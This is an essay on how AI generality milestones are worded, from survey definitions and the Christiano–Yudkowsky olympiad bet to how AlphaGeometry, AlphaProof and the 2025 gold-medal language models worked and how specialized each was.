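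Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, put the same definition to researchers in 2023. They also asked about full automation of labor (FAOL), which is reached when, for any occupation, "machines could be built" that do it better and more cheaply than people. This wording allows specialized systems even more clearly, since each occupation can have its own machines.

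The difference from a single-system criterion lies in the order of two phrases. Write D(m, t) for "machine m does task t well enough".

- Any machines: for every task t there is a machine m such that D(m, t).
- One machine: there is a machine m such that, for every task t, D(m, t).

If the tasks and standards are the same, a system that meets the one-machine version of a milestone also meets the any-machines version, but not the other way round. The one-machine version therefore cannot come true earlier, and a forecaster who gives it a higher probability than the any-machines version by the same date has made a mistake.

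Grace and colleagues also asked about 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry and building a payment website. A task counted as feasible if "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year", even if nobody had built the system yet. Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore whether a lab would choose to build it. This avoids a problem with Metaculus's *Montezuma's Revenge* criterion, which may go unmet because nobody bothers to train a suitable system. However, a judgment about what a lab could do is harder to check than a demonstration.

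The forecasts suggest that people may pay little attention to such wording. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116, although the two definitions describe nearly the same situation. Neither definition requires a single system, so such a requirement cannot explain the gap of almost 70 years. Grace and colleagues did not know the cause. They suggested that some respondents might have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or might have imagined companies adopting the machines, despite an explicit instruction to consider only feasibility. If respondents could overlook that instruction, some may also have pictured one all-purpose machine when they read "machines".

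*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes a survey with more explicit wording. Participants estimated when AI systems would "collectively" do a certain share of human tasks at least as well as a typical person. The survey counted tasks rather than jobs, so an AI that did half of a lawyer's tasks would count toward the percentage even if the firm still needed the lawyer.

### Drexler's services

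A collection of specialized systems could have general abilities even if no single agent within it had them all. The engineer Eric Drexler makes this argument in *Reframing Superintelligence: Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence*, a report published in 2019 by Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler describes AI as a growing range of services, each of which does a bounded job, such as translating a document or designing a part. One of those jobs is developing new AI services. Once machines can do that job too, if someone thinks of a task that none of the existing services does, the collection can produce a service for it.

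Drexler distinguishes the ability to learn from the ability to do something well. People use the same brain for both, as when a surgeon learns surgery and later performs it. Developers can separate the two by training a system in one place and then deploying fixed copies that do the job without learning anything more.

Drexler's argument fits well with Chollet's. Chollet credits the researchers for a chess program, because they did the adapting. In Drexler's picture, machines have taken over the researchers' work, and the process of making services can itself acquire new skills. Chollet's main reason for refusing to count specialized systems would not apply to that process, even if each service it produced were as narrow as Deep Blue.

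A capable person can start on an unfamiliar task the same morning, while a service that does not yet exist has to be developed first. The difference hardly matters if development takes minutes, but if it takes a year and a large budget, the collection of services is general only in the loose sense that today's software industry is. The AI Impacts definition of full automation does not distinguish between these cases, because it requires only that machines "could be built".

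Someone also has to divide a large job into parts and combine the results. Drexler answers that planning and coordination can be services too. But if people still do that work, the machines are not "unaided" and do not meet the HLMI criterion. A criterion that covers every task therefore requires far more than a list of four tasks, even when it allows any number of machines.

The case for accepting any system is less straightforward when the concern is safety than when it is work. A program that could design a dangerous virus would be a threat whether or not it could do anything else. But Drexler thought a system's form mattered a great deal for controlling it. He argued that a collection of services with limited tasks and resources need not pose the same dangers as one agent pursuing its own long-term goals. A criterion that accepts either kind would give the same warning about both.

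### The Christiano–Yudkowsky bet

The AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how suddenly AI would transform the world. They looked for a prediction they disagreed on that would be resolved fairly soon, and they chose one about the mathematics olympiad. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) defines the event as an AI built before the contest winning gold in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025, under the time limits for human contestants. Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%.

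Yudkowsky and Christiano bet reputation instead of money. Yudkowsky had put the probability of an AI winning gold at 16%, and Christiano had put it at 8%. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit, because log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1. If not, Christiano would earn about an eighth of a bit, because log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13. The amounts differ because both men considered gold unlikely, so a win would be stronger evidence about whose forecast was better than the lack of one.

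Christiano separately gave a 4% probability that an AI would solve the hardest problem on the paper, which he defined in advance by a rule. The hardest problem would be number 6, unless number 6 was geometry, or number 6 was algebra and number 3 was combinatorics, in which case it would be number 3. The rule avoids subjects where a machine might solve problems by routine calculation and favors combinatorics, the study of counting and arrangements, which often requires a new idea.

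The bet's terms did not mention generality. One commenter, a former olympiad silver medallist who had served on the jury of a similar contest, saw this as a problem. The 2015 paper had two geometry problems, an equation in whole numbers, a functional equation (a puzzle about finding an unknown function) and an easy combinatorics problem. A program with a dedicated tool for each type might score 35 points and win gold without coming close to solving the last problem. The commenter thought the probabilities of 8% for gold and 4% for the hardest problem could be this close only if the bet was restricted to general problem solvers.

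Christiano agreed that specialized tools might win in a favourable year. He later clarified his position on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the bet, writing that his main concern had been a more traditional theorem prover taking gold when the cutoff was low. He named GPT-f, an OpenAI language model trained to write formal proofs. His clarified terms allowed formal or ordinary proofs and let a system divide its computing power among a hundred different approaches, as long as any choice between them was automatic. A system counted as one entry if it had a computing budget and a procedure fixed beforehand, whether or not it used a single set of weights.

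In July 2024, Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* provided a test case for this question. AlphaProof had solved problems 1, 2 and 6, and AlphaGeometry 2 had solved problem 4. Together they scored 28 points, one short of gold. Christiano later commented that the pattern of solved problems matched well what he had expected machines to find easy, and that such abilities would be enough for gold in 10–20% of years.

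DeepMind's two systems fell one point short and took up to three days on some problems, far beyond the contestants' time limit. The one-point shortfall understates the gap, since the bet gave no partial credit and the systems would have needed to solve a whole fifth problem. Still, they failed because of score and speed, not because they were specialized. If the cutoff had been 28 and the computers fast enough, they would have won the bet for Yudkowsky.

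The rule about the hardest problem, which has an exception for algebra, worked as Christiano intended. Only five contestants solved problem 6 that year, and DeepMind called it the hardest in the competition. But according to Epoch AI, problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so the rule applied to problem 3, which AlphaProof did not solve. Burnham described AlphaProof's solution to problem 6 as a long, tedious analysis of cases that no mathematician would want to read. Without the exception, AlphaProof would have met every condition of the 4% prediction except the time limit with a brute-force proof.

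Yudkowsky won the bet a year later, when OpenAI announced a gold-medal score from an experimental language model on the 2025 problems. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes the researcher Alexander Wei's statement in the announcement that the result came "not via narrow, task-specific methodology". A commenter on Christiano's post later reported that the Manifold market had resolved yes and that Christiano had confirmed it.

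### Other rules for the same medal

Christiano borrowed his conditions from the IMO Grand Challenge, which a group of computer scientists had announced in 2019. Its aim, according to its website, was to "build an AI that can win a gold medal in the competition". The AI would receive each problem in Lean, a language for formal proofs, and return a proof that a computer could check in ten minutes. The organisers also wanted the program to be open source before the contest, a condition that Yudkowsky called a "foolish little real-world obstacle". In 2020, Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, told Quanta Magazine that an entry that year would "probably get a zero".

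These rules never excluded specialized systems, and in practice they favoured them. A program built for Lean could meet the format requirement at once, while most general language models in mid-2025 wrote much better proofs in English than in Lean. After the gold announcements of July 2025, Eric Wieser wrote in the Lean community's chat archive (2025) that he did not think anybody was claiming to have met the challenge's presumed conditions. The new systems were not open source, and their proofs were not in Lean. Another participant pointed out that nobody had made the rules official. Jason Rute had already concluded in the Lean community's archive (2021) that the challenge was essentially about whether and when a computer could win gold.

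Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, a market on the 2025 contest, was more permissive. It allowed formal or ordinary proofs and unlimited computing power within the contestants' time limit. A trader asked whether the winner had to be a single AI or could combine several language models. The reply was that any AI system would qualify and that many already consisted of several smaller AIs. Another trader thought the question was pedantic because every reasonable definition of an AI would include such combinations.

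| Criterion | Could two specialized systems count together? | Why the 2024 result did not meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano–Yudkowsky, gold | Yes, with an automatic way to choose between them | One problem too few, and too slow |
| Christiano's hardest problem | Yes, on the same terms | Problem 3 unsolved |
| IMO Grand Challenge | Nothing in the proposed rules against it | Below gold, not open source, and the geometry proof was not in Lean |
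| Manifold market on 2025 | Yes | Only the 2025 problems counted |

The side conditions seem to have affected prices more than the number of systems did. One trader noticed that real-money markets gave about a 30% chance of gold, compared with 70% on Manifold, which uses play money. Another guessed that the real-money markets required an open-source AI. On the market about the bet, Manifold traders argued over deadlines, computing time, the number of attempts and whether the input had to be formal. All of these could have changed the outcome, but none concerned how general the winner was.

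### Matching the rule to the purpose

Refusing to count specialized systems is a mistake for anyone who has to deal with the direct effects of AI doing a particular task, such as an employer, a trade union or an official responsible for a particular danger. For example, a chess organiser in the mid-1990s who was worried about players secretly using computers needed to know when any program would play like a grandmaster. If she had waited for a general program that also loved poetry, like the one Hofstadter imagined, she would have been unprepared for years.

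Counting specialized systems is a mistake for anyone who wants to use one milestone to predict others. An observer who took Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory as a sign that computers would soon draft contracts would have been badly wrong. Anyone making such predictions needs a criterion that requires breadth and, ideally, limits how much developers can prepare the system for the test.

Christiano wanted to make predictions of this second kind, but his terms accepted any machine. He wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI that changes the world on a very large scale, from 25% to 40%. That moves the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, which implies he thought a gold medal was about twice as likely if transformative AI was coming by 2040 as if it was not. An update that large seems reasonable if a general model reasons its way to a medal, but too large if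 a theorem prover happens to get an easy exam.

He also expected gold to raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very rapid jump in AI's abilities, from 30% to 50%, because a win would suggest that progress depends more on engineering effort and what people choose to work on than on steadily larger models. A specialized winner would support this conclusion at least as well as a general one, because it would show how far a determined team could get in a neglected field. A win by a specialized system could therefore justify this revision but not his other one.

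## How specialized were AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof?

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry2 and AlphaProof, which together came within a point of olympiad gold in 2024, both worked only on mathematics. AlphaGeometry2 was more specialized because it could handle only plane geometry, while AlphaProof could attempt any statement that someone could write in Lean. Each system combined parts that would be useless in another field with parts from earlier work on games or text.

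### AlphaGeometry's language and engine

A geometry proof often needs an auxiliary construction, such as an extra point or line that the question doesn't mention, and there are infinitely many to choose from. In the original AlphaGeometry, described in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a language model only proposes these constructions. All the deduction is done by a symbolic engine, a program that derives new facts from given ones by fixed, hand-written rules.

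Both parts use a language made for plane geometry. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) lists the language's nine basic statements, which cover equal lengths, equal angles, equal ratios, parallel lines, perpendicular lines, points on one line, points on one circle, and angles or ratios with a fixed value. These statements cannot express a problem about prime numbers, or even all of geometry. After leaving out combinatorial geometry, which mixes shapes with counting, Trinh and colleagues could translate 75% of the olympiad's geometry problems since 2000, and those 30 problems became their test set. The problems they could not translate included geometric inequalities, such as a proof that one length is always greater than another.

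The engine, which does not learn from experience, has two parts. One applies rules of the form "if X then Y", where X and Y are geometric statements. The other does algebra with angles, lengths and ratios. Suppose the engine has derived that four lengths satisfy a/b = b/c and d/c = a/d. The first equation gives ac = b² and the second gives ac = d², so b = d. The engine finds such consequences by taking logarithms, which turns equations between ratios into linear equations, and solving those by Gaussian elimination, a standard textbook method. It alternates between the two parts until no new facts appear, usually within seconds or minutes on ordinary processors.

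### One proof through the loop

Trinh and colleagues illustrate the system with the school geometry theorem that if sides AB and AC of a triangle are equal, so are the angles at B and C. Understanding AI's *A DeepMind AI rivals the world's smartest high schoolers at geometry* explains the reasoning behind the last step.

1. The engine starts from AB = AC and derives everything it can. It runs out of new facts before it reaches the goal.
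2. The language model takes the text of the problem as input and adds one sentence to it: let D be the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine starts again with the extra point. It can now use the fact that BD = DC.
4. Triangles ABD and ACD have three matching sides, so their angles match too. The angle at B therefore equals the angle at C, and the loop stops.

Harder problems need more rounds of the loop. The solution to Problem 3 of the 2015 olympiad needed three auxiliary points and, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGeometry*, 109 logical steps. The system also explores many alternatives in parallel, keeping the 512 most promising sets of constructions at each round, and stops after 16 rounds.

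The loop, in which one program proposes and another checks, is not specific to geometry. It can work even if many proposals are poor, as long as some are good and the checker is strict. The Fields medallist Ngô Bảo Châu thought it made sense for AI researchers to try geometry first because finding solutions "works a little bit like chess", with few sensible moves at each step.

### A language model that knows only geometry

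AlphaGeometry's language model is a transformer, the type of neural network used in chatbots, but it has only 151 million weights, about an eighth as many as Gato. Its vocabulary has 757 entries, too few for it to hold a conversation about an everyday subject like football, however it was trained.

AlphaGeometry's language model could not have learned from human proofs, because hardly any olympiad geometry proofs exist in a form that a computer can read. Trinh and colleagues instead used the system's deduction engine to make training material. They generated nearly a billion random sets of starting assumptions and let the engine derive every fact it could from each. Any of these facts could serve as a theorem, and a tracing procedure worked backwards from it to the few assumptions its proof needed.

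Sometimes a proof depended on a point that the theorem did not mention. In one example, the theorem is that line HA is perpendicular to line BC, and the proof uses two other points, D and E, that aren't needed to draw either line. The procedure removed such points from the question and put them into the proof as auxiliary constructions. From millions of such examples, a model can learn when an extra point helps, without seeing a human solution.

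Trinh and colleagues generated theorems and proofs on 100,000 processors for three days. After removing duplicates, they had 100 million theorems with proofs, 9 million of which included auxiliary constructions. None of the 30 test problems was among the 100 million. They trained the model on all 100 million and then fine-tuned it on the 9 million.

### How much the engine does alone

AlphaGeometry solved 25 of the 30 test problems, and the average gold medallist would have solved 25.9. Trinh and colleagues also measured how much each part of the system contributed by running versions with parts missing or replaced (an ablation study).

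| Set-up | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Engine's geometry rules only | 7 |
| Wu's method, the previous record | 10 |
| Full engine, with algebra | 14 |
| Full engine, with GPT-4 proposing constructions | 15 |
| Full engine, with constructions from hand-written human rules of thumb | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry, its model trained only on the 9 million proofs with constructions | 21 |
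| AlphaGeometry, its model not fine-tuned on those proofs | 23 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

Wu's method, which dates from the 1970s, turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations. In theory it can settle all 30 problems, but many take longer than the 48 hours Trinh and colleagues allowed for each attempt.

More than half of AlphaGeometry's score came from an engine that involves no machine learning. The language model added 11 problems. GPT-4, a far larger general-purpose model, added only one in the same role, even with detailed instructions and examples. Hand-written rules of thumb added four. In 2023, a small model with the right training was much more useful for this task than a general-purpose one. The comparison was somewhat unfair to GPT-4 because it had no extra training on geometry, but it may also have seen published solutions to the test problems.

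AlphaGeometry's language model was adapted to its particular engine as well as to geometry. In the version that scored 21, the model had not trained on the 91 million proofs that the engine could complete without help, and it proposed worse constructions as a result. Trinh and colleagues reasoned that a good construction depends on what the engine can do with it. The full model might well propose less useful points if it were paired with a different engine.

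AlphaGeometry did not need all of its training data or computing power. It still solved 21 problems with a fifth of the data, and also when it kept 8 alternatives at each round instead of 512. The trained model mattered most on the hardest problems. On a wider set of 231 problems, including textbook exercises, AlphaGeometry solved 98.7%, compared with 92.2% for the engine with hand-written rules.

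AlphaGeometry reached one milestone despite its narrowness. The olympiads of 2000 and 2015 each had two geometry problems, and it solved all four. A coach of the American olympiad team recommended full marks for its solutions, which makes 14 points in each year, enough for a bronze medal. AlphaGeometry would therefore have met a criterion of "a medal score on a past olympiad", even though it could not process the other four problems in each year.

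### AlphaGeometry2's 42 problems

AlphaGeometry2 kept the same basic design and improved nearly every part of it. Its language can express 88% of the olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 66% for the original. The earlier figure of 75% excluded combinatorial geometry. Chervonyi and colleagues added statements for sums of angles and lengths, for questions that ask for a value, and for points that move along a line or circle. The remaining 12% of problems involve three-dimensional shapes, inequalities, non-linear equations or an unspecified number of points.

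The engine became more than 300 times faster. On 25 problems that it could not solve alone, it exhausted its deductions in an average of 3.4 seconds, compared with almost 20 minutes for the old engine. It can also discover that two points with different names are the same point, which the old engine could not handle. Suppose lines *a* and *b* cross at X, and the task is to prove that X lies on a certain circle, which may be hard to do directly. The language model can propose a new point X′ where line *a* meets the circle. If the engine proves that X′ also lies on line *b*, then X′ must be the point where the two lines cross, which is X, so X lies on the circle.

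Chervonyi and colleagues replaced the small language model with several larger ones based on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. Most of these models used only Gemini's design. They started with random weights and trained only on about 300 million machine-made geometry theorems. They also received more information from the engine before proposing a construction: which facts it had derived, which would follow if the goal were true, and which looked true in an accurate diagram.

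AlphaGeometry2 runs several searches in parallel. Some try a few approaches over many rounds, while others try many approaches over a few rounds. When a search fails, it saves any facts it has proved about the original problem to a shared store that the other searches can use.

AlphaGeometry2 solved 42 of the 50 geometry problems in its test (84%), compared with 27 (54%) for its predecessor. The new engine alone solved 16, so the other 26 needed auxiliary constructions. A model limited to its single most likely suggestion, without a search, solved 2 of those 26. With 32 varied suggestions, it solved 9. Most of the success therefore came from trying a great many constructions and testing them with a fast engine.

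Six of the eight failures were problems that the language could not express. The other two call for advanced techniques, such as inversion, that the engine lacks. Chervonyi and colleagues also tested the system on 30 very hard problems that experts had nominated for olympiads but no olympiad had used, and it solved 20.

### Starting from a model that already knew mathematics

AlphaGeometry2's success does not seem to depend on its custom language. Chervonyi and colleagues translated all their training data into English phrases such as "construct points d e f g such that a d g are collinear". A model trained on the English version solved as many olympiad problems as a model of the same size trained on the original. Replacing the small custom vocabulary with a general one of 300,000 entries made no difference either. If the custom language had been essential, a general model trained on ordinary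 text would have little hope of matching AlphaGeometry2.

They then took a version of Gemini with 3.3 billion weights that had already trained on mathematical text, and fine-tuned it on the geometry data. At first it predicted the proofs better than a model of similar size that started with random weights. After about 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of geometry training, the two models predicted the proofs about equally well and solved about the same number of problems. But they proposed slightly different constructions, so the system solved more problems when it used both.

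The model's specialization therefore came mainly from its training data and from being paired with the engine. Ordinary English was good enough for proposing constructions. The experiment tested only geometry, so it doesn't show how much of the pretrained model's ability in other areas of mathematics remained after fine-tuning.

Chervonyi and colleagues also had their models write whole proofs without the engine. The models could not complete any, although most individual steps were valid or at least plausible. The researchers took this as a sign that language models might one day work without such tools, but only once they were faster and no longer hallucinated.

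### How AlphaProof searches for a proof

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) treats a formal proof as a one-player game. The position consists of the available facts and the goals still to be proved. A move is a tactic, a short command that changes the position in Lean, for example by simplifying a goal or splitting it in two. Lean rejects any tactic that does not work, and the game ends when no goals remain. Each tactic subtracts one point from the score, so shorter proofs score higher.

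AlphaProof's neural network has 3 billion weights. For each position it produces a selection of promising tactics and an estimate of how many steps remain. A search program uses both. From any position, it follows the tactic *a* with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · p(a) · √N / (n(a) + 1)

Q(a) is high if the proof looks nearly finished after tactic a. p(a) is the probability the network gives that tactic, after a small adjustment, and n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it. N is the total number of tries for all tactics from that position, and c sets the balance between the two terms. The search tries likely tactics early, but the bonus for each one shrinks as its tries add up, so the search tries other tactics too.

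AlphaZero used a rule of the same type to choose chess moves. DeepMind had to adapt it for mathematics in two main ways. First, a chess position has a limited number of legal moves, but a tactic can be almost any piece of text, so AlphaProof samples some tactics and then samples more along promising paths. Second, when a goal splits into several parts, AlphaProof has to prove all of them, so it concentrates its search on the part that looks hardest.

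### Eighty million problems

AlphaProof's early training was broader than AlphaGeometry's. Its network first learned to predict text by training on about 300 billion tokens of computer code and mathematical writing. It then trained on 300,000 examples of tactics from Mathlib, a library of human-written Lean proofs. After that, it learned from its own successful proofs through reinforcement learning.

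AlphaProof needed a large supply of different problems to learn mathematics, but people had written far too few in Lean. DeepMind therefore fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. It turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each. On a sample of 50 olympiad problems, its translations were correct 60% of the time. AlphaProof could still learn from wrong translations by trying to prove or disprove them. During training, a scheduling program favoured problems that AlphaProof had solved in some recent attempts but not in others.

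Translating the problems took about 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips), and the main training took another 80,000. Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that most academic groups could not afford this much computing.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof keeps training after it receives the problem. Gemini writes variants of it, including simpler cases, more general versions and possible intermediate steps, and further rounds of rewriting produce hundreds of thousands of them. AlphaProof trains on the variants and the original until it finds a proof. Hubert and colleagues describe this as making a "specialist agent" out of a "generalist model", although the generalist model also only does Lean proofs.

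Google DeepMind tested AlphaProof on 258 past olympiad problems, none of them pure geometry, and on problems from the Putnam, an American contest for university students.

| Average computing per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days, with training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days, with training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

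AlphaProof's general network reached about three quarters of the final olympiad score before any training on variants. The remaining quarter came from further training aimed at one set of target problems, which took an enormous amount of compute. This makes AlphaProof hard to judge under a criterion that requires a single set of weights, because the network that solves a hard problem has been altered slightly to suit that problem. DeepMind can do this extra training for several problems together, which produces one altered network, or for each problem separately, which produces several.

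### The silver medal of 2024

DeepMind stopped AlphaProof's main training and fixed its settings before the 2024 olympiad problems came out. People translated the problems into formal language, although DeepMind's automatic translator also successfully translated Problems 1, 2 and 6 in a side experiment.

| Problem | Subject | Solved by | Time | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 2–3 days | 7 |
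| 2 | Number theory | AlphaProof | 2–3 days | 7 |
| 3 | Combinatorics | Neither | – | 0 |
| 4 | Geometry | AlphaGeometry2 | 19 seconds | 7 |
| 5 | Combinatorics | Neither | – | 0 |
| 6 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 2–3 days | 7 |

AlphaProof alone would have scored 21 points and AlphaGeometry2 alone 7. DeepMind needed both because Mathlib had hardly any olympiad-style geometry. It lacked basic ideas such as the circle that fits inside a triangle, so nobody could state many of the problems in Lean. The use of two systems was due at least as much to this gap as to any limit of AlphaProof's method.

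Problem 4 asked for a proof that two angles add up to 180°. The original AlphaGeometry could not have attempted it, because its language could not express such a sum. Human contestants would typically have used trigonometry or other calculations. AlphaGeometry2 needed one extra point, E, placed so that angle AEB was a right angle, which created pairs of similar triangles that linked the two angles.

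A general-purpose model also contributed to AlphaProof's results. Problems 1, 2, 5 and 6 required an answer as well as a proof, and AlphaProof can only prove or disprove a given statement, so DeepMind had Gemini 1.5 Pro generate 500 candidate answers to each, using a programming tool. The right answer was always among them. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each candidate. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers for Problem 1 and 98% for Problem 2, but only 7% for Problem 6. The combined system was thus less specialized than AlphaProof itself, since it relied on Gemini for training problems, practice variants and candidate answers.

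### A brute-force proof and two failures

Hubert and colleagues present Problem 6 as evidence of progress on problems that demand "novel insights". Greg Burnham read the proof for Epoch AI and found a long analysis of cases, which suggests otherwise. The problem gives a property of a function. A person would typically use that property to prove general facts about the function, starting with the fact that it never takes the same value twice, and then build on those facts. AlphaProof instead applied the given property over and over. None of the seven different solutions in the organisers' guide for markers resembled AlphaProof's.

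The proof deserved its seven points, because Lean had checked every step and both judges awarded full marks. But as with chess, the fact that people find a problem hard is weak evidence that a machine solved it through insight.

The two combinatorics problems offered no such route. According to Burnham, contestants made no progress on them unless they saw a deeper structure. AlphaProof also did much worse at combinatorics on past olympiads, so its failures here were not just bad luck. With the most computing power, it solved 75.7% of the past number theory problems and 72.6% of the algebra problems, but only 20.3% of the combinatorics problems.

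A lack of creativity could explain AlphaProof's weak results in combinatorics, but so could the difficulty of writing combinatorics problems in Lean. In a small test, DeepMind's translator correctly translated 81.3% of algebra problems and 76.9% of number theory problems, but only 33.3% of combinatorics problems. Even the human experts failed to formalize Problem 5 on the first day. If the translator mistranslated most combinatorics problems, AlphaProof had far fewer suitable ones to practice on, and better translations might improve its score without any new method. Both explanations could be true, and the published results don't show how much each contributed.

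### What the systems could not attempt, and what could carry over

AlphaGeometry2 was too specialized to ever win a gold medal. It could earn at most 7 of the 42 points in 2024, and 14 in a year with two geometry problems. AlphaProof could attempt five of the six problems in 2024, worth 35 points, and gold required 29. A gold medal was therefore possible despite its specialization, but it fell short because it was weak at combinatorics.

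AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof could not attempt tasks outside mathematics, although the methods behind them apply more broadly. Neither system could take the SAT from page images or sit a Turing test, so they were no closer than Deep Blue to meeting Metaculus's general-AI criteria.

| Part | Tied to its subject? | What another field would need |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's language and engine | Yes, apart from the algebra method | A new language and new rules |
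| Its 100 million training problems | Yes, but the recipe is not | An engine, a source of random problems and a tracing procedure |
| Its language model | The weights are, the design is not | Training from scratch |
| The loop of proposing and checking | No | A reliable checker |
| Lean and Mathlib | To formal mathematics | Definitions of the field's basic ideas |
| AlphaProof's trained network | To proofs in Lean | New training |
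| AlphaProof's search and reinforcement learning | No | A reliable checker and millions of problems |
| Training on variants of one problem | No | A way to write variants, and a checker |

Trinh and colleagues argue that their method could work in any part of mathematics where proofs must introduce something the question does not mention. They compare a geometry proof line by line with a proof of an inequality from the 1964 olympiad and show that both fit the same pattern. But they concede that the method's components are difficult to build. Combinatorics, for instance, had only the beginnings of a formal language, and building a strong engine requires deep knowledge of its field.

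AlphaProof was less specialized than AlphaGeometry. Lean already covers many branches of mathematics, so DeepMind did not have to build an engine for each. One network learned algebra, number theory and some university-level analysis. But Hubert and colleagues point out that contest problems use a fixed stock of known concepts, whereas research mathematicians also invent new ones. They leave open whether training on variants of a problem would help with that.

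Nearly every reusable method in the table needs a checker, which is the main obstacle to using these methods outside mathematics. For this reason, Understanding AI doubted in January 2024 that AlphaGeometry's approach was an important step toward general intelligence. A language model can produce many bad ideas and still be useful if another program reliably picks out the good ones, but no program can do that for most problems people want to solve, such as writing a legal brief or planning how to reduce homelessness. The objection applies equally to AlphaProof, whose training depends on Lean to check proofs. It is a strong reason not to treat either system's score as a measure of progress on problems without a checker, but it does not apply to fields with automatic tests, such as parts of programming.

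Google DeepMind was already trying a less specialized approach. Its July 2024 announcement mentioned an experimental system, built on Gemini, that reasoned in ordinary language and did not need problems translated into a formal language. DeepMind had tried this system on the same six problems and said the results "showed great promise", but did not give a score.

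## How general were the models that reached olympiad gold in 2025 and 2026?

Before the 2025 olympiad, a specialized system looked more likely to win gold than a general one. In a forecast for Epoch AI, Greg Burnham gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold, almost all of it from scenarios in which it solved five or six problems by brute force. He gave only a 5% chance that its creativity would impress him. He also gave a 5% chance that a language model would either find a creative solution or solve Problem 3 or 6, which come last on each day and are usually the hardest.

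Burnham expected little of language models because the best general-purpose ones could solve only two of the six problems on the USAMO, a similar American contest held earlier that year. He blamed their training. Developers had made them good at mathematics mainly by rewarding correct short answers, which a program can check at once, but olympiad graders judge whole proofs.

In July, OpenAI and Google each announced that a language model had solved Problems 1 to 5, scoring 35 points out of 42, the minimum a student needed for gold. Google published no result for AlphaProof, so nobody can judge Burnham's 70% forecast. The event he had given a 5% chance did happen, at least on a literal reading, because both models solved Problem 3.

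### OpenAI's experimental model

OpenAI's model was a research version unavailable to the public. Alexander Wei wrote in the announcement, which Willison reproduces, that the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, read the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former olympiad medallists graded each proof independently, then agreed unanimously on its score. Wei credited the result to general-purpose reinforcement learning and test-time compute (the computing a model uses while working on an answer), and denied that it depended on any narrow method.

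Wei's colleague Noam Brown compared the model with earlier AI champions at Go and poker. He wrote that researchers had spent years on each of those systems, which mastered one domain and did little else. "But this isn't an IMO-specific model," he added. He said OpenAI had developed techniques that made language models much better at tasks whose results are hard to verify. The model could also think for hours, while OpenAI's first reasoning model had thought for seconds.

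The claim about verification matters more for generality than the medal does, because a technique that worked without an automatic checker could avoid AlphaProof's main limitation. But OpenAI did not explain how its technique worked. The Decoder reported criticism that the company had disclosed little about the model's architecture, training data and costs. It also reported that experts questioned how far the results would carry over to other fields.

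*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, a roundup of the announcements, called the claim to generality the most impressive thing about OpenAI's result. An OpenAI statement quoted in *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* said, "This wasn't a system built for math." OpenAI described the model as the same kind of language model that it trains for language, coding and science. It also said that the team had not planned to attempt the olympiad until it saw promising results in testing. This account is evidence against months of preparation for the exam, but only OpenAI's word supports it.

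"The same kind" of model is a weaker claim than "the same model", since two models of one kind can be trained very differently. Brown was more specific in August, when he said that OpenAI had used the olympiad model, unchanged, in its entry for a programming contest. By his account, one set of weights did well in two subjects, though developers can obtain many problems with reliable solutions in both.

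### Google's version of Deep Think

Google used an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode in which its general-purpose model explores several possible solutions in parallel and combines them before answering. Unlike AlphaProof a year earlier, it read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit.

Google was more open than OpenAI about how it had prepared the model. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that Google trained this version with new reinforcement learning techniques that could use more data on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving. Google also gave the model access to a curated collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems, and included "some general hints and tips" on approaching olympiad problems in its instructions.

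These additions make the model less general to different degrees. Hints don't change the weights, and any user could type similar ones. The extra training did change the weights, so the medal result came from a version of Gemini specially prepared for proofs. The collection of solutions is harder to classify, because "access" could mean that Gemini trained on them or that it could read them while it worked, which the rules forbid human contestants to do.

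Willison contrasted this preparation with OpenAI's claim that it had not optimized its model for the olympiad. Outsiders cannot compare the two training programmes, because Google listed its preparations while OpenAI published a general denial. The difference may be smaller than it looks, since a model can practise thousands of contest proofs in ordinary mathematical training without its developers regarding that practice as "IMO-specific".

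Olympiad coordinators graded Google's solutions by the same criteria as students' solutions, and the olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score. Luong and Lockhart note that this review did not cover Google's system, its processes or the underlying model. The grade therefore shows that the proofs were correct, but not how general the model was.

### What "no tools" rules out

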